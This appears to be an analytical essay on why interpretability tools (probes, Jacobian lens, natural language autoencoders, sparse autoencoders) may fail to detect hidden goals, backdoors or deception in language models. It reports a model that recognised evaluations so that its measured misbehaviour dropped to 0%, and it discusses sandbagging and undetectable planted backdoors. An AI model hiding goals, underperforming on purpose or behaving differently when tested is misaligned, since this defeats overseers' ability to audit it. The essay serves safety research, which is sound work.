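An auditor with probes for deception and power-seeking will learn nothing directly about a goal that involves neither. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this approach assumes people can list the possible goals and specify each one well enough to probe for it.

One way around this would be to probe for goal-directedness in general. Rajcic and Søgaard describe an attempt by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to distinguish the activations of models trained with sparse feedback from those of models trained with dense feedback. They assumed that sparse feedback makes a model more goal-directed. Such a classifier might detect a goal nobody had named, but only if that goal was similar enough to the ones in its training examples.

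A probe can also score well in tests and still miss the cases that matter. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but fail on a model that deceived people strategically. An auditor who relied on the benchmark score would greatly overestimate how often the detector catches strategic deception.

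### Concepts that don't come from human text

Interpretability tools may detect features learned from human text more easily than features that form in post-training. Marks and colleagues call this a "streetlight effect", after the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see better there. If they are right, researchers will mostly find features learned from human text, even if many others formed in post-training.

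Suppose half of all hidden goals use inherited concepts and the other half use machinery that no current tool can read. Even if a tool could detect every goal in the first half without false alarms, finding nothing would lower the probability of a hidden goal only from 10% to 5.3%. Running the tool again, or running a better one with the same limitation, would not lower the probability further.

Researchers can sometimes interpret mechanisms that training builds from scratch, as they did with the Sokoban networks, but in that case they knew what a plan would look like. An auditor of a language model might have no idea what form a new kind of goal would take.

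### What the Jacobian lens can't list

The Jacobian lens can list only single tokens, which is a problem for concepts that take several tokens to name. Its developers give the example of "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. The lens lists "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the reader has to notice that they belong together. More abstract concepts may be spread over so many tokens that no single token stands out.

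The swapping experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggest that the lens sometimes misses concepts the model is using. When swapping an intermediate concept failed to change the model's answer, the lens had usually not shown the original concept strongly. The model may have been using a representation of that concept that doesn't match any single token.

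In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the readings are noisy and mostly meaningless. Those layers may do only low-level work, such as parsing sentences, or they may contain concepts in a form the lens can't read, because the lens relates each layer to the final one and the early layers are far from it. The researchers can't yet tell which is true. Even in the middle layers, some readings are words nobody can make sense of, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

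A more worrying gap concerns things a model does without deliberation. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss how language models keep count of the characters in a line of text, which helps them predict when the line will break. The count doesn't appear among the concepts the lens reads unless the task explicitly calls for it. An auditor using the lens on ordinary text would therefore see no sign of this count, even though it affects what the model writes.

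A well-practised harmful behaviour might be invisible in the same way. A model that had learned to put less effort into certain tasks might no longer need to represent "effort" or "sabotage" in a form it could put into words. A plan that needs several steps of flexible reasoning is more likely to show up, because the model does much of that reasoning with representations the lens can detect.

The lens's developers have no general way to predict whether the model will use these representations for a given task. They think the lens could be very useful for monitoring, but they decline to claim that monitoring with it would be sufficient or that a sophisticated plan would have to appear in it.

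### What a description leaves out

Natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details, which is a problem for positive results. This can also weaken clean results, because an auditor who has learned to ignore odd claims that appear only once may ignore a true one.

The descriptions are also incomplete, and the ones for Claude missed 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations. They could easily miss a goal, since even a small part of an activation can have a large effect.

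A model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model might be unable to describe its trigger even though other techniques can detect it. The researchers don't know whether a natural language autoencoder would find such information.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained models to answer a researcher's questions about an activation. Rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one of these models gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. If such a model answered that an activation contained no hidden goal, the answer would be weak evidence until someone had measured how often the model gave that answer wrongly.

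Each autoencoder reads only one layer, so a test in the wrong place can come out negative even when the model has a plan. In the test that edited "rabbit" to "mouse", steering often changed Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme, so the model was using something at that point. But when Fraser-Taliente's team replaced the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change. Direct replacement worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the team used the layer at which earlier researchers had found the rhyme plan.

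Describing every token of a 100,000-token transcript at a single layer would take about 50 million tokens of text, so auditors have to sample. If a goal appeared in the descriptions of 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 40% of the time. If it appeared in 0.1%, the chance would be about 5%. Training the autoencoder also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model much smaller than the leading commercial models, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

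### The part that sparse autoencoders don't explain

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs an activation exactly. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the error is significant and "shows no signs of going away". Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 trying to reduce it, but now says it was unclear what a smaller error meant, because nobody knew how small it had to be for any particular purpose.

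Training an autoencoder to reduce its average error does little to make it represent rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one activation in 10 million, and leaving it out doubles the error on that activation. The average error then rises by one part in 10 million, so training will favour using a feature for something more common. But a goal that becomes active once in 10 million tokens could matter a great deal, for example if it affected what the model did when someone gave it access to its own weights.

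Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a related worry about ideas that a model pieces together from many documents, none of which states them directly. A goal formed during training could be both rare and unstated.

The DeepMind team had also predicted that probes built from a few of these features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. The team still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody expected. That is a good reason to include them in an audit, but it doesn't make finding nothing with them much more convincing.

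### Several explanations for one network

An auditor may find a harmless mechanism that seems to explain everything a model does. Another mechanism may explain the same behaviour equally well, even though finding the harmless one feels more conclusive than finding nothing.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it could check whether only the first is true, check whether only the second is true, and accept either.

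The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone. They found many that made no errors, and for each one they found several consistent accounts of what its neurons were computing. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. Each algorithm passed this test perfectly in more than one place.

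These rival explanations cause no problems in such a small network, because they all give the right answer for each of the four possible inputs. In a language model, researchers can test an explanation on only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Two explanations might fit every tested input but give different answers on others, as the two route-finders do on a five-by-five grid. An auditor who stopped after finding the harmless explanation would not know about the other.

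The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because four inputs give researchers very few chances to tell explanations apart. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people could accept several explanations as long as each one predicts what the network will do or lets them control it. Those who want a single explanation would need stricter tests. For an audit, predicting behavior on new inputs seems the more useful standard, because it would expose an explanation that described the network as harmless but failed outside the original tests.

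Networks can also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. If someone removes a suspected mechanism and the behaviour continues, another part of the network may have taken over. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the removed part produced the behaviour before the experiment.

Cryptographic theory sets a harder limit on what inspection can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that some deliberately planted behaviour can't feasibly be found even with full access to the weights. This limit need not apply to goals that arise in training, where nobody is deliberately disguising anything. The Alignment Research Center draws a similar distinction in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, saying that its theorems about backdoors are relevant to deceptive alignment only as far as the analogy holds.

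### Reasons to expect audits to keep working

Marks and colleagues give three reasons why audits of a model's internals may remain workable. If the persona selection model is right, dangerous behaviour will come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, so auditors can make a reasonable list of things to look for. A network will also represent a deceitful Assistant much as it represents deceitful people in its training text, which gives auditors plenty of examples for their probes. Finally, the character's traits may be active while the model writes, as researchers found in models with emergent misalignment.

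Anthropic already relies on this to some extent. Before releasing a model, it monitors probes for a list of traits chosen by its researchers, including deception and awareness of being tested. If Marks and colleagues are right, even these fairly simple methods could catch a large share of cases.

The argument is strongest for goals that belong to a character. It doesn't cover a router that chooses between characters and has an aim none of them shares, and it is weaker if long reinforcement learning builds new mechanisms in the model.

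Researchers could test the limits of this optimism by training two groups of models to have the same hidden goal. One group would learn it from stories about a character who has it, and the other through long reinforcement learning on tasks that reward it but never describe it. If the same probes detected the goal much more often in the first group, auditors would have reason to be less reassured when probes find no hidden goal in a model after heavy reinforcement learning.

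### Whether interpretability can provide high assurance

Neel Nanda used to think that interpretability offered a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will provide them for superintelligent AI without a major breakthrough. He thinks people may be right that a deceptive AI could easily fake its words but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. However, he thinks those who make this common argument hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either.

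He suspects that networks contain some clean, interpretable structure and a long, messy tail of special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure. He asks how much of a model someone would have to understand to rule out deception, and whether 99% would be enough or it would take 99.99%. He is more hopeful that interpretability could show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that failing to find misalignment would be weak evidence that there is none.

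One reader replied that anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood. Another answered that, as far as they knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it covered. A third questioned whether rebuilding activations from features counts as understanding, because the exact strength of each feature might carry information that nobody has interpreted. If so, running only the "understood" part could still run the hidden behaviour.

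Another reader thought that experiments might make internal methods look worse than they are. Companies put far more effort into making their models sound friendly than researchers do with their model organisms, so a commercial model's text may be less trustworthy, relative to its activations, than a model organism's. This is plausible, and it is a reason to use activations as well as text, but an auditor still wouldn't know how often a search of the activations will miss something.

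Nanda still wants interpretability to be one layer of defence among several. Probes that need little compute could check everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to slower methods. Such a layer doesn't have to be more accurate than the others, as long as it makes different mistakes.

In the invented example, suppose three methods each catch 60% of hidden goals. If their errors are independent, a clean result from all three lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 0.8%. If they all miss the same goals, the probability is still close to 5%. Methods that all depend on concepts from human text are likely to miss some of the same goals. Combining a probe with a behavioural test that varies the purpose of a task may work better, because a practised habit could change how much work the model completes even if it leaves no concept that a probe can read.

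*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes a similar view of what is achievable. Nanda's team has stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, which it says still feels far out of reach. It now judges methods by how well they do on tasks with a measurable outcome, such as finding a goal that other researchers have implanted in a model.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example to explain the pivot. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers steered its activations away from this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda's team considers this a success for interpretability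 even though nobody fully understood what was happening inside the model. The team also warns that researchers have to check that such results aren't side effects of the steering.

This approach can measure catch rates, but only for goals that resemble the ones in the tasks. The researchers here also overturned a clean result, which they questioned because the drop to 0% was unexpected. They would have no such reason for suspicion if a hidden goal had never caused any misbehaviour.

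The team doesn't rule out that the more ambitious approach could succeed with enough time. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks the reader to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories. If confidently ruling out a hidden goal requires such a breakthrough, researchers who choose projects for their measurable results on current models may be less likely to achieve one.
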